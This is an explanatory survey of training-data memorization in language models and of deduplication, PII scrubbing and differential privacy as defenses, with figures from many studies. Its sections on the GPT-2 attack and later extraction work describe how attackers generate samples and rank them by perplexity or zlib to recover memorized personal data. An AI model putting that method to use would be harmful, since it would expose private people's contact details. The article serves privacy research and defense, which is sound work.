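# Deduplication and PII scrubbing of training data as defenses against memorization

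## Memorization and the two data defenses

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can generate text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a large body of writing, much of it scraped from the web. With the right prompt, a model can reproduce passages from its training data word for word, including software licenses, pages of novels and private people's phone numbers. *Memorization* is a model's retention of specific training text. *Extraction* is the recovery of that text, or of personal details in it, by querying the trained model.

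Two defenses change the data before training begins and leave the training algorithm unchanged. *Deduplication* removes exact copies of text from the dataset and, in some versions, *near-duplicates*, which match another text except for small changes. *Scrubbing* finds *personally identifiable information* (PII) and deletes it or replaces it with a mask or a substitute. PII identifies a person either alone, like a full name, or in combination, like a birth date and a postal code.

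### How training leaves text recoverable

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token in the data, given the tokens before it. For a sequence x₁ … xₙ the quantity to minimize, the loss, is

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the optimal solution to next-token prediction is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Correct predictions lower the loss whether the model is applying a rule of grammar or reproducing somebody's street address.

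Many researchers nonetheless expected large models to memorize very little, because datasets were huge, training passed over them only a few times, and the average loss on training text was close to the average loss on text kept out of training. The gap was about 10% for GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues later attacked. But these averages hid a small number of training examples with abnormally low losses, and those are the examples an attacker can hope to recover.

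The harm from a recovered example depends partly on the stage of training it came from. *Pretraining* builds the general model from web text. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, observe that personal data is inevitably present at that scale unless developers remove it. Much of that data was already public somewhere, however. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as a hospital's notes or a company's e-mail, which may never have been public. Fine-tuning also comes last, and King and Saade warn that models are more likely to memorize data from late in training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how a document's effect on a model fades as training continues. They inserted documents into a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and tracked how much each insertion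 raised the model's probability for the document. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of some 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

Protecting only the fine-tuning data does not remove what the model memorized earlier. If a company scrubs its own records and fine-tunes a public model on them, the resulting model can still leak pretraining text.

### The attack on GPT-2

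Carlini and colleagues presented their attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. It targeted the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had already deduplicated those pages at the document level. The attack needed only the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigned to text.

The team first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. The first batch started from an empty prompt. The second did too, but the team flattened the model's probabilities over the first 20 tokens to make the openings more varied. The third started from prompts of five to ten tokens taken from web pages.

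The second stage was to rank the samples by how likely they were to be training text. This is *membership inference*, a test that tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest such test uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and one that gives every token 90% has a perplexity of about 1.1. Lower perplexity on held-out text indicates a better model. For an attacker, unusually low perplexity on a particular string suggests that the model may have memorized it.

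Ranking samples by perplexity alone worked poorly, because GPT-2 also gave high probability to uninteresting text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one sentence repeated many times. The team therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with that of a smaller GPT-2 or with the text's compressed size under the program zlib. Zlib compresses repetitive text well but not random-looking strings, so if the large model easily predicts such a string, the most likely explanation is that it was in the training data. Among samples generated from the empty prompt, the team inspected 100 under each ranking and found memorized text in 9 under the perplexity ranking and 59 under the zlib ranking.

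The team ranked three batches of samples in six ways and took 100 samples from each ranking, for a total of 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized samples. Forty-six contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The team inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples, so 604 is a lower bound on the number memorized.

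Some of the recovered strings occurred in just one training document, but that document usually repeated the string. One random sequence of 87 characters appeared ten times on its page, and others appeared dozens or hundreds of times. GPT-2 was also trained on the whole dataset about 12 times, so these strings are not evidence of memorization after a single exposure. Deduplication by document leaves repeats within a document in place.

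### Where extraction stands now

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) far exceeded the earlier count of 604. It found 591,475 distinct 50-token sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, in a billion tokens of the model's output.

Most such counts concern *verbatim memorization*. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) defines a training string as memorized in this sense if some prompt makes the model output exactly that string. The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce all 50 only about once in 200 tries, so an exact match is hard to explain by fluency. But a verbatim test misses other outputs that cause the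 same privacy loss. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, a model attaches the right phone number to a named man in a sentence that never occurred in training.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) require text the model never saw as a control. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages dated after the training cutoff. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

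Such averages are low, but the rate for a single work can be much higher. The same team tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. By that standard, 68.5% of the novel was memorized, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries per passage. The rest of the memorized text is detectable from the model's probabilities, but no realistic number of queries would extract it. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), found that memorization varies widely across models and books. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly complete *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's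 Stone* when given the book's first few words, yet most of the 14 models in the study did not memorize most of the 200 books.

The evidence on personal details is mixed. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 prompts that contained only a blank e-mail header. The replies contained on average 374 distinct addresses from the Enron e-mails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence that was part of the training data. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google audited a newer model family and found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. This is encouraging, but the audit looked for personal information only in outputs that closely matched training text, so it would not have counted a phone number in a new sentence.

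Researchers can also use membership inference alone to measure memorization, without trying to make the model produce the text. They usually score it by *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known tests, which required training 128 comparison models for each attack. Its AUC never reached 0.7 against models trained in the typical way, with one pass over the data.

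A membership inference attack with a respectable AUC can still identify very few training texts. Banaei and colleagues compared their OLMo model with a twin trained the same way but without the inserted documents. A real attacker would not have such a twin. The attack's AUC was 0.767, but when they set it to wrongly flag only 1% of outside documents, it caught just 3.8% of the inserted ones. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a defense that improves one score may not improve the other.

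### What each defense targets

Repetition strongly increases memorization, and deduplication removes extra copies of text whatever the content. GPT-2, for example, had memorized the entire MIT software license, which appears thousands of times on the web. Deduplication would cut those copies to one. A PII scrubber would leave the license largely unchanged because it contains hardly any personal information.

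Scrubbing can mask personal information that appears only once, such as a patient's name and phone number in a single e-mail, where deduplication has nothing to remove. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) defines *direct identifiers* as values unique to one person, such as a full name, a phone number or a bank account. *Indirect identifiers*, or quasi-identifiers, are less obvious targets because each one doesn't identify anyone on its own, but several together may. A profession, a town and the date of an accident can be enough. The benchmark consists of 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which human annotators marked what would need masking. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that indirect identifiers made up 63% of the annotated tokens and direct identifiers 4.4%.

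Developers commonly combine two tools to find PII automatically. Fixed patterns catch items with a regular form, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. For names, they use *named-entity recognition* (NER), software that tags names, places, dates and similar items in running text. Most scrubbers rely on NER, and the key measure of such a tool is *recall*, the share of the items sought that it finds. Real taggers miss some of these items, and some secrets are not among the items they look for.

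Suppose an employee e-mails a colleague the password "wren-4417-tal", which appears nowhere else in the dataset. Deduplication leaves it in because there is only one copy. A typical PII scrubber may well miss it too, because it isn't a name and doesn't look like a phone number or an e-mail address. A developer could add a rule to remove whatever follows the word "password", but that would help only if the employee had used the word. The password is less exposed than a string with a thousand copies, but a model can still be trained on it more than once if training makes several passes over the dataset, as fine-tuning on a small dataset often does. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, halving the dataset and training on it twice raised the AUC of membership inference from 0.620 to 0.744.

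Unlike deduplication and scrubbing, *differential privacy* (DP) changes the training algorithm instead of the data, and it does not depend on anyone recognizing a secret. It limits how much adding or removing one record can change the trained model. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, a training algorithm A must satisfy Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ, where smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection. In practice, the algorithm caps each record's contribution to every update and adds random noise. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, this way from the start, with ε at most 2. It performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), treats two copies of a sequence as two separate records.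 The guarantee therefore weakens with repetition. The factor e^ε is about 7 for a sequence that occurs once and about 22,000 for one that occurs five times. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, write that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Google tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google had trained without DP.

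## Removing repeated text: the C4 experiments

C4 is a collection of about 360 million English web documents that Google assembled for training language models. Google had already tried to remove repetition by computing a hash, a short code derived from the text, for every paragraph and dropping paragraphs whose hashes matched. A hash changes completely when a single character changes, so this step caught only identical paragraphs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) showed how much repetition remained. They built two methods to remove it, then trained models on the cleaned data to measure the effect.

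### Exact repeats and the suffix array

One method finds any long run of text that occurs more than once in the dataset, even if the documents containing it have nothing else in common. Comparing every position with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and built a *suffix array*, which works like an alphabetical index to every position in that sequence.

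A suffix is the text from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six of them, and in alphabetical order they are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The right-hand column, 6 4 2 1 5 3, is the suffix array. Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so a single pass down the list, comparing each suffix with the next, finds the repeats. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. In the same way, "na" occurs at positions 5 and 3. The computer stores only the positions, and the time it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

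For C4, the team flagged neighbors in the array that shared at least 50 tokens. When two documents share such a run, the method deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of that document. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, but when the team read through 25-token matches, they found none that were accidental, and they doubled that length to 50 to be safe. Building the array took under 12 hours on one 96-core machine, and deduplication took less than another hour. By comparison, training one of their larger models took more than five days on much more powerful hardware.

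### Near-duplicate documents and MinHash

Exact matching can miss documents made from the same template. C4 contains flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities, the months and the number of flights a week. If these changes come often enough, no stretch of identical text reaches the 50 tokens needed for a match. The other method therefore compares whole documents and removes near-duplicates.

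It represents each document as the set of all its five-word runs and measures the overlap between two sets A and B by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of runs in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A 104-word page with no internal repetition has 100 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters the five runs that contain it, so the two versions share 95 of 105 distinct runs, for a similarity of 0.90. Two scattered changes lower the similarity to 0.82, and three lower it to 0.74, even though 97% of the words still match.

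C4 has about 65 quadrillion possible pairs of documents, too many to compare directly. *MinHash* finds the pairs worth comparing. A hash function assigns each five-word run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. For each document, the program keeps only the lowest number. Every run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the lowest number in the pair, and the two documents' lowest numbers match if both documents contain that run. The chance of a match is therefore exactly the Jaccard similarity, s.

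One agreement is weak evidence, so Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. A given group agrees with probability s²⁰ and fails with probability 1 − s²⁰. All 450 fail with probability (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, so

P(candidate pair) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

At s = 0.8, a single group agrees only about 1.15% of the time, but with 450 groups the chance of at least one agreement is about 99.5%. That chance falls to about 30% at s = 0.7 and about 1.6% at s = 0.6, so the grouping turns a gradual measure into a nearly yes-or-no test. It also avoids most comparisons, because the program needs to compare only documents that have a group in common.

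The candidates then go through two stricter checks. The program first computes the true Jaccard similarity and keeps pairs above 0.8, which discards the 30% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 that got through. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, divides by the length of the longer document, and subtracts the result from 1. This *edit similarity* must also exceed 0.8. The second check matters because a set doesn't record how often a run occurs. A page that prints one long paragraph ten times has nearly the same set of runs as a page that prints it once, but is much longer.

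Finally, the program links matching documents into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C do not match directly. The thresholds also miss some near-duplicates. The 104-word page with three changed words would remain as a separate document, and such leftovers are one source of the memorization that persists after deduplication.

### How much of C4 was repetition

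The team applied both methods to C4 and to three other datasets: RealNews, a collection of news articles from the web; LM1B, a benchmark of single sentences from news commentary; and the English part of Wiki-40B, a cleaned copy of Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Documents that were near-duplicates | Tokens in exact repeats of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
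| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B has few exact 50-token repeats because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. The two methods largely agreed on C4, where 77% of the documents that the near-duplicate method removed also contained an exact 50-token repeat.

Most of C4's near-duplicate clusters (1.8 million) were pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Much of the repeated text looked machine-generated. One garbled 61-word passage about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in the training set, and a notice about downloading desktop wallpaper occurred 40,340 times.

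### Three models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, about the size of the largest GPT-2. They trained one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model trained for about two *epochs*, or passes over its data. They drew 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from each model without a prompt, and counted a token as copied if it fell inside a 50-token run that appeared verbatim in the training data. They also prompted the models with 32 tokens from documents with near-duplicates in the training set, from training documents without any, and from documents the models had never seen. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were copied.

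| Training data | No prompt, one epoch | No prompt, two epochs | Prompt from duplicated training text, two epochs | Prompt from unique training text, two epochs | Prompt from unique unseen text, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% | 34.34% | 0.41% | 0.22% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% | 3.15% | 0.41% | 0.23% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% | 4.67% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

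The reductions from the two methods were about tenfold and fourteenfold after one epoch, and sixfold and ninefold after two. The paper's headline figure is tenfold. Only one model of this size was trained on each dataset, so the differences between the two methods may be partly chance.

In the prompted tests, deduplication cut copying of duplicated text by a factor of seven to eleven. For unique text, the copying rate was 0.41% both before and after removing near-duplicates. Removing exact repeats lowered it to 0.23%, but the rate for unseen text fell by a similar amount. This is probably because documents with no near-duplicate can still contain stock phrases and notices found elsewhere, which the exact method removed. The gap between the rates for seen and unseen unique text, which is a better sign of memorization of that text, hardly changed.

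"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" counts every copied run of text as a problem, whether it is a phone number or a common phrase. Most of the copied text examined was fairly innocuous, and much of it was advertising. On privacy, the paper states that deduplication is not enough to remove secrets such as bank passwords and medical records, which in its view should never be in training data. It also warns that deduplication may do harm. Credits and attributions often recur across documents, so the exact method could delete an attribution but leave the passage it belongs to, and a model would learn the content without its source. Some tasks also need memorization, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

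### The effect on model quality

Models trained on the original and deduplicated data had similar perplexity overall on C4's held-out documents. The deduplicated models did worse on held-out documents with near-duplicates in the training set, but this is not much of a drawback, because the original model had in effect already seen those documents. This overlap affected 4.6% of C4's held-out set, and it can make a model look considerably better than it is. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out text with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the rest.

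A fairer comparison uses text from another source. On Wikipedia, removing exact repeats from C4 lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity by almost 3 points, even though the model trained on less text. Smaller models that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 1 point, so the improvement is probably real.

A more recent paper, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), measured the harm from leaving repeats in. It held the share of repeated tokens at 10% and varied the repetition from a large pool of documents repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. Models did worst between these extremes. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats, which left it only as good as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. The exact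 percentage is uncertain because it depends on a curve fitted to six small models, but damage peaked between the extremes at every model size tested.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, found that MinHash deduplication generally improved models but that the effect varied greatly across languages. Some languages showed little or no improvement.

Developers now use both methods together on far larger collections. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, hashing whole documents cut a pool of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. MinHash with a check of the true Jaccard similarity reduced it to 9.8 billion. A suffix-array step then removed repeated runs of at least 500 bytes, which made up 14% of the remaining text. This version always keeps at least one copy of a repeated run, which reduces the risk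 of deleting an attribution everywhere. The team then deliberately restored some repetition by sampling high-quality documents several times. This may improve the model's abilities, but it also increases the exposure of those documents' contents.

### Ten copies against one

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how much a few extra copies matter. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in a model's training data and in a large amount of text the model generated without prompts. They then scaled the generated counts to an amount of text equal to the training set. After this scaling, a model that had memorized everything perfectly would produce a sequence with ten copies in the training data ten times as often as a sequence with one.

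On average, the models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Regeneration rose *superlinearly*, meaning faster than the number of copies, and roughly with its cube. This held for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, for longer and shorter sequences, and for several sampling methods. The models still fell far short of perfect memorization, especially for unique sequences, which they very rarely reproduced. Because the relationship is superlinear, cutting ten copies to one would reduce regeneration by a factor of about a thousand, rather than the factor of ten expected if it were proportional to the number of copies.

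In the 117-million-parameter model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled regeneration at nearly every level of duplication. Unique text was regenerated more often too, which deduplication cannot prevent. The factor of three may not carry over to other settings. Between the first and second epochs, the share of copied tokens rose by only 20% to 40% in the two models trained on deduplicated C4, and it fell in the model trained on the original C4.

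The steepness of the curve also depends on the test. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. They gave it 100 tokens of an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 correctly. Under ordinary training, the share of passages they could extract grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each further copy added less than the one before. A plausible reason the curve is steeper without a prompt is that the model has to generate the opening of a passage by chance as well as continue it, and repetition makes both more likely. When an attacker supplies the opening, repetition helps only with the continuation. For personal details in fine-tuning data, experiments have found a roughly linear relationship between repetition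 and extraction.

The risk from a given number of copies depends on the size of the training set and the model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly all their tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the training set was larger. A model with 8 billion parameters memorized text after fewer copies than one with 1 billion. A developer who trains a larger model on the same data may therefore need to deduplicate more strictly to get the same protection.

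### The extraction attack before and after

Kandpal and colleagues tested deduplication against the generate-and-rank attack that Carlini and colleagues had used on GPT-2. They generated a million samples from a model trained on the original C4 and a million from one trained on C4 without exact repeats. The first set contained 1,427,212 unique 400-character sequences from the training data, and the second contained 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

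For the ranking stage, they took 25,000 copied and 25,000 new sequences from each model's output and measured how well three membership inference scores separated the copied from the new. Two are the comparisons with zlib and with a reference model, here the smallest GPT-2. The third compares the model's perplexity on a text with its perplexity on the same text in lowercase.

| Score | AUC, original C4 | AUC, exact repeats removed |
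|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lowercase | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication made two of the scores much weaker but barely changed the reference-model score. This is surprising because, in another of the paper's experiments, all three scores were close to chance for sequences that occurred once in the training data. The paper suggests that the few sequences a deduplicated model still copies may be unusual in a way that makes them easier to recognize. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two columns cover different sets of sequences. Deduplication left an attacker far fewer copied passages to find, but the best of the three scores still detected copied passages almost as well as before.

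Kandpal and colleagues measured the twentyfold reduction on two of the three models that Lee and colleagues had trained, the original and the one without exact repeats. The earlier tenfold reduction came from the same pair but was measured differently. It is based on a share of all generated tokens, so an advertisement counts every time the model repeats it, while the twentyfold figure counts each distinct sequence once. Their agreement shows that the reduction does not depend on one way of counting, but not that a second pair of models, trained on other data, would improve by as much.

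## What deduplication leaves behind

### Two early warnings

The first sign of what deduplication misses came from the three C4 models that Lee and colleagues had trained. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether text that was common in the original C4 was still easier to extract from those models after deduplication. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

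The model trained on the original C4 completed 3.6% of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in that dataset, and the model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2%. Above about 100 copies, deduplication no longer helped. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with any lower count. A perfect filter would have left at most one copy of each passage, so the original count should hardly have mattered. Carlini and colleagues suspected that any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

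Some of these completions may reflect predictable text rather than memorization. In the paper's main experiment, which used passages from the Pile, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test passages even though it hadn't trained on that dataset. Most of the passages it completed were number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the Pile completed 40%.

Another comparison in the same paper seemed to favor deduplication. Meta had trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. But Meta had also dropped parts of the Pile and added other sources, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from deduplication.

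The Pythia models allowed a more direct test because their developers trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated version. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* ran the same billion-token test on four Pythia models as on GPT-Neo 6B. It then used the rate at which new copied sequences were still appearing to estimate how many more would appear with further output.

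| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Deduplication lowered the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one, and both deduplicated models copied more often. The estimates are rough lower bounds, so the 5% drop means little, but neither model showed anything close to the tenfold reduction on C4.

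According to the paper, the deduplication was too coarse. Pythia's developers had used MinHash to compare whole documents, which leaves a repeated passage in place if the documents around it differ. That can't be the full explanation, because the same method worked well on C4. The kind of text may matter. Google had already removed identical paragraphs from C4, whereas the Pile includes much source code, where the same license notice can appear at the top of thousands of otherwise different files. Code snippets and open-source licenses were prominent among the passages that GPT-Neo models of every size had memorized. The paper does not explain the higher copying rate.

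### What a near-copy is worth

Neither warning included a measurement of how much a near-duplicate adds to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this in *Mosaic Memory* while designing copyright traps. These are invented passages that an author hides in published text so that a later test can show whether a model trained on that text. A trap works only if it occurs many times, and deduplication removes repeated text, so the team tried making every copy slightly different.

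They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and planted ten copies of each in its own public-domain book. In the altered versions, one copy stayed intact and the other nine each had different random changes. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the 100 books for one epoch, and used a membership inference test to try to distinguish the intact passages from 100 similar ones the model had never seen.

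| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact, nine with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One exact, nine with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

Changing four tokens in each copy barely weakened memorization, yet it can be enough to defeat a standard filter. Suppose two 100-token form letters differ by one token in each 25-token quarter. The longest run they can share is 48 tokens, which happens when one change is at the very start of a quarter and the next is at the very end of the following quarter. A filter that looks for 50-token matches therefore removes nothing. When Shilov and colleagues spread four changes through their passages in this way, the longest run that any two copies shared averaged 41 tokens, and the AUC was still 0.86.

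Comparing whole documents may also miss the letters. In a 100-word document, four scattered changes lower the Jaccard similarity to about 0.66, below the 0.8 threshold used on C4.

In January 2026 the same team published a fuller study in *Nature Communications*. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, expressed the value of a near-duplicate (a "fuzzy duplicate" in the paper) as a fraction of an exact copy. They called this fraction ρ. They again planted one exact copy and nine altered ones of each passage, trained a model on the result, and recorded the AUC. They then trained more models on one exact copy, two exact copies and so on, until they found the number ν that gave the same AUC. One of the original ten was itself exact, so

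ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1).

In one run with ten tokens changed, the ten copies had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies accounted for 5.36 of these, or about 0.60 each. This measure is useful because it depends little on how strongly a model memorizes overall. With 20 tokens changed, three membership tests gave values of 0.455, 0.452 and 0.455.

The averages for GPT-Neo 1.3B over five runs were:

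| Tokens changed out of 100 | Value of one altered copy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract puts the contribution at up to 0.8 of an exact copy, which corresponds to about five changed tokens in this table. The team repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Across the four models, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with ten tokens changed and from 0.13 to 0.19 with fifty.

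Copies altered in other ways also kept much of their effect. When the team cut a passage into 20-token pieces and inserted one random token between them, each copy was still worth 0.83 of an exact one. With ten random tokens between pieces, the value was 0.70. Scattering the pieces separately through the training data gave only 0.48, so the model did more than memorize each piece on its own. Reordering tokens weakened the effect more than inserting random ones did. Shuffling short pieces until 10% of token pairs were in the wrong order lowered ρ to about 0.53.

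Most of these results come from membership inference. To test extraction, Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of each planted passage and compared its continuation with the real one. The average edit similarity was 0.34 after ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten had ten tokens changed, and 0.11 after a single copy. Near-duplicates therefore brought the output closer to the original than a single copy did. But even with ten exact copies, the team extracted only 5 of the 100 passages word for word, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often near-duplicates alone would make a passage fully extractable.

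### Near-duplicates in real datasets

In the 2024 preprint, Shilov and colleagues searched a version of the Pile for near-duplicates of passages that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times. Almost 30% of these passages had at least one near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed, and 10% had more near-duplicates than exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only text that occurred at least twice.

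Near-copies complicate studies that rely on naturally repeated text. Some of the thousandfold increase that Kandpal and colleagues found for ten copies may have come from near-copies they did not count.

The 2026 article examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut its size by almost half. The team took 100 passages, each 100 tokens long and still occurring about 1,000 times, and searched for text that differed from one of them by a small number of token insertions, deletions or substitutions. On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

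The team then estimated that a 50-token filter would leave an average of 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each passage, and 6,000 within 30. In a separate test with near-duplicates taken from SlimPajama, each one 21 to 30 edits away contributed 0.67 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The remaining near-duplicates could therefore contribute more than the 1,000 exact copies that the filter would remove.

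These counts should be treated with caution. The team searched only 5% of the dataset and scaled up the result. It also counted a near-duplicate as removed only if it shared a 50-token run with the chosen passage, whereas a real filter would also remove some that matched other text. The team deliberately chose heavily repeated passages because it did not expect a random one to have many near-duplicates. The figures therefore describe licenses, templates and popular quotations much better than private correspondence. Even in a form letter, the copies mainly reinforce the shared wording, not a recipient's name that appears in only one letter.

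A greater privacy concern is confidential text that people reuse with small changes. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a news article from Imperial College London, where the research took place, Ntumba (2026) gives the example of colleagues on a secret project. One asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail summary, another to rewrite slides, and a third to draft talking points. If a developer trained on those chats, the prompts might differ too much for a filter to remove any of them. How much they reinforced each other would depend on how much wording they shared. Ntumba writes that reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but the experiments support this only for light edits.

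### Wording or meaning

Shilov and colleagues tested rewording by having three language models paraphrase the planted passages and using the paraphrases in place of the altered copies. A paraphrase by Llama 3 8B was worth 0.13 of an exact copy, one by Mistral 7B 0.21, and one by GPT-4o 0.34. That order matches how much of the original wording each model kept. GPT-4o's paraphrases preserved an average of 29 four-token runs, and Llama's preserved about 8. A copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random was worth more, 0.43 of an exact copy, even though the replacements garble the meaning.

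Preserving the meaning raised ρ a little. With ten tokens changed, ρ was 0.65 when the replacements fitted the context and 0.54 when they were random. The team concluded that memorization is mainly syntactic, in the sense that overlapping tokens matter much more than shared meaning.

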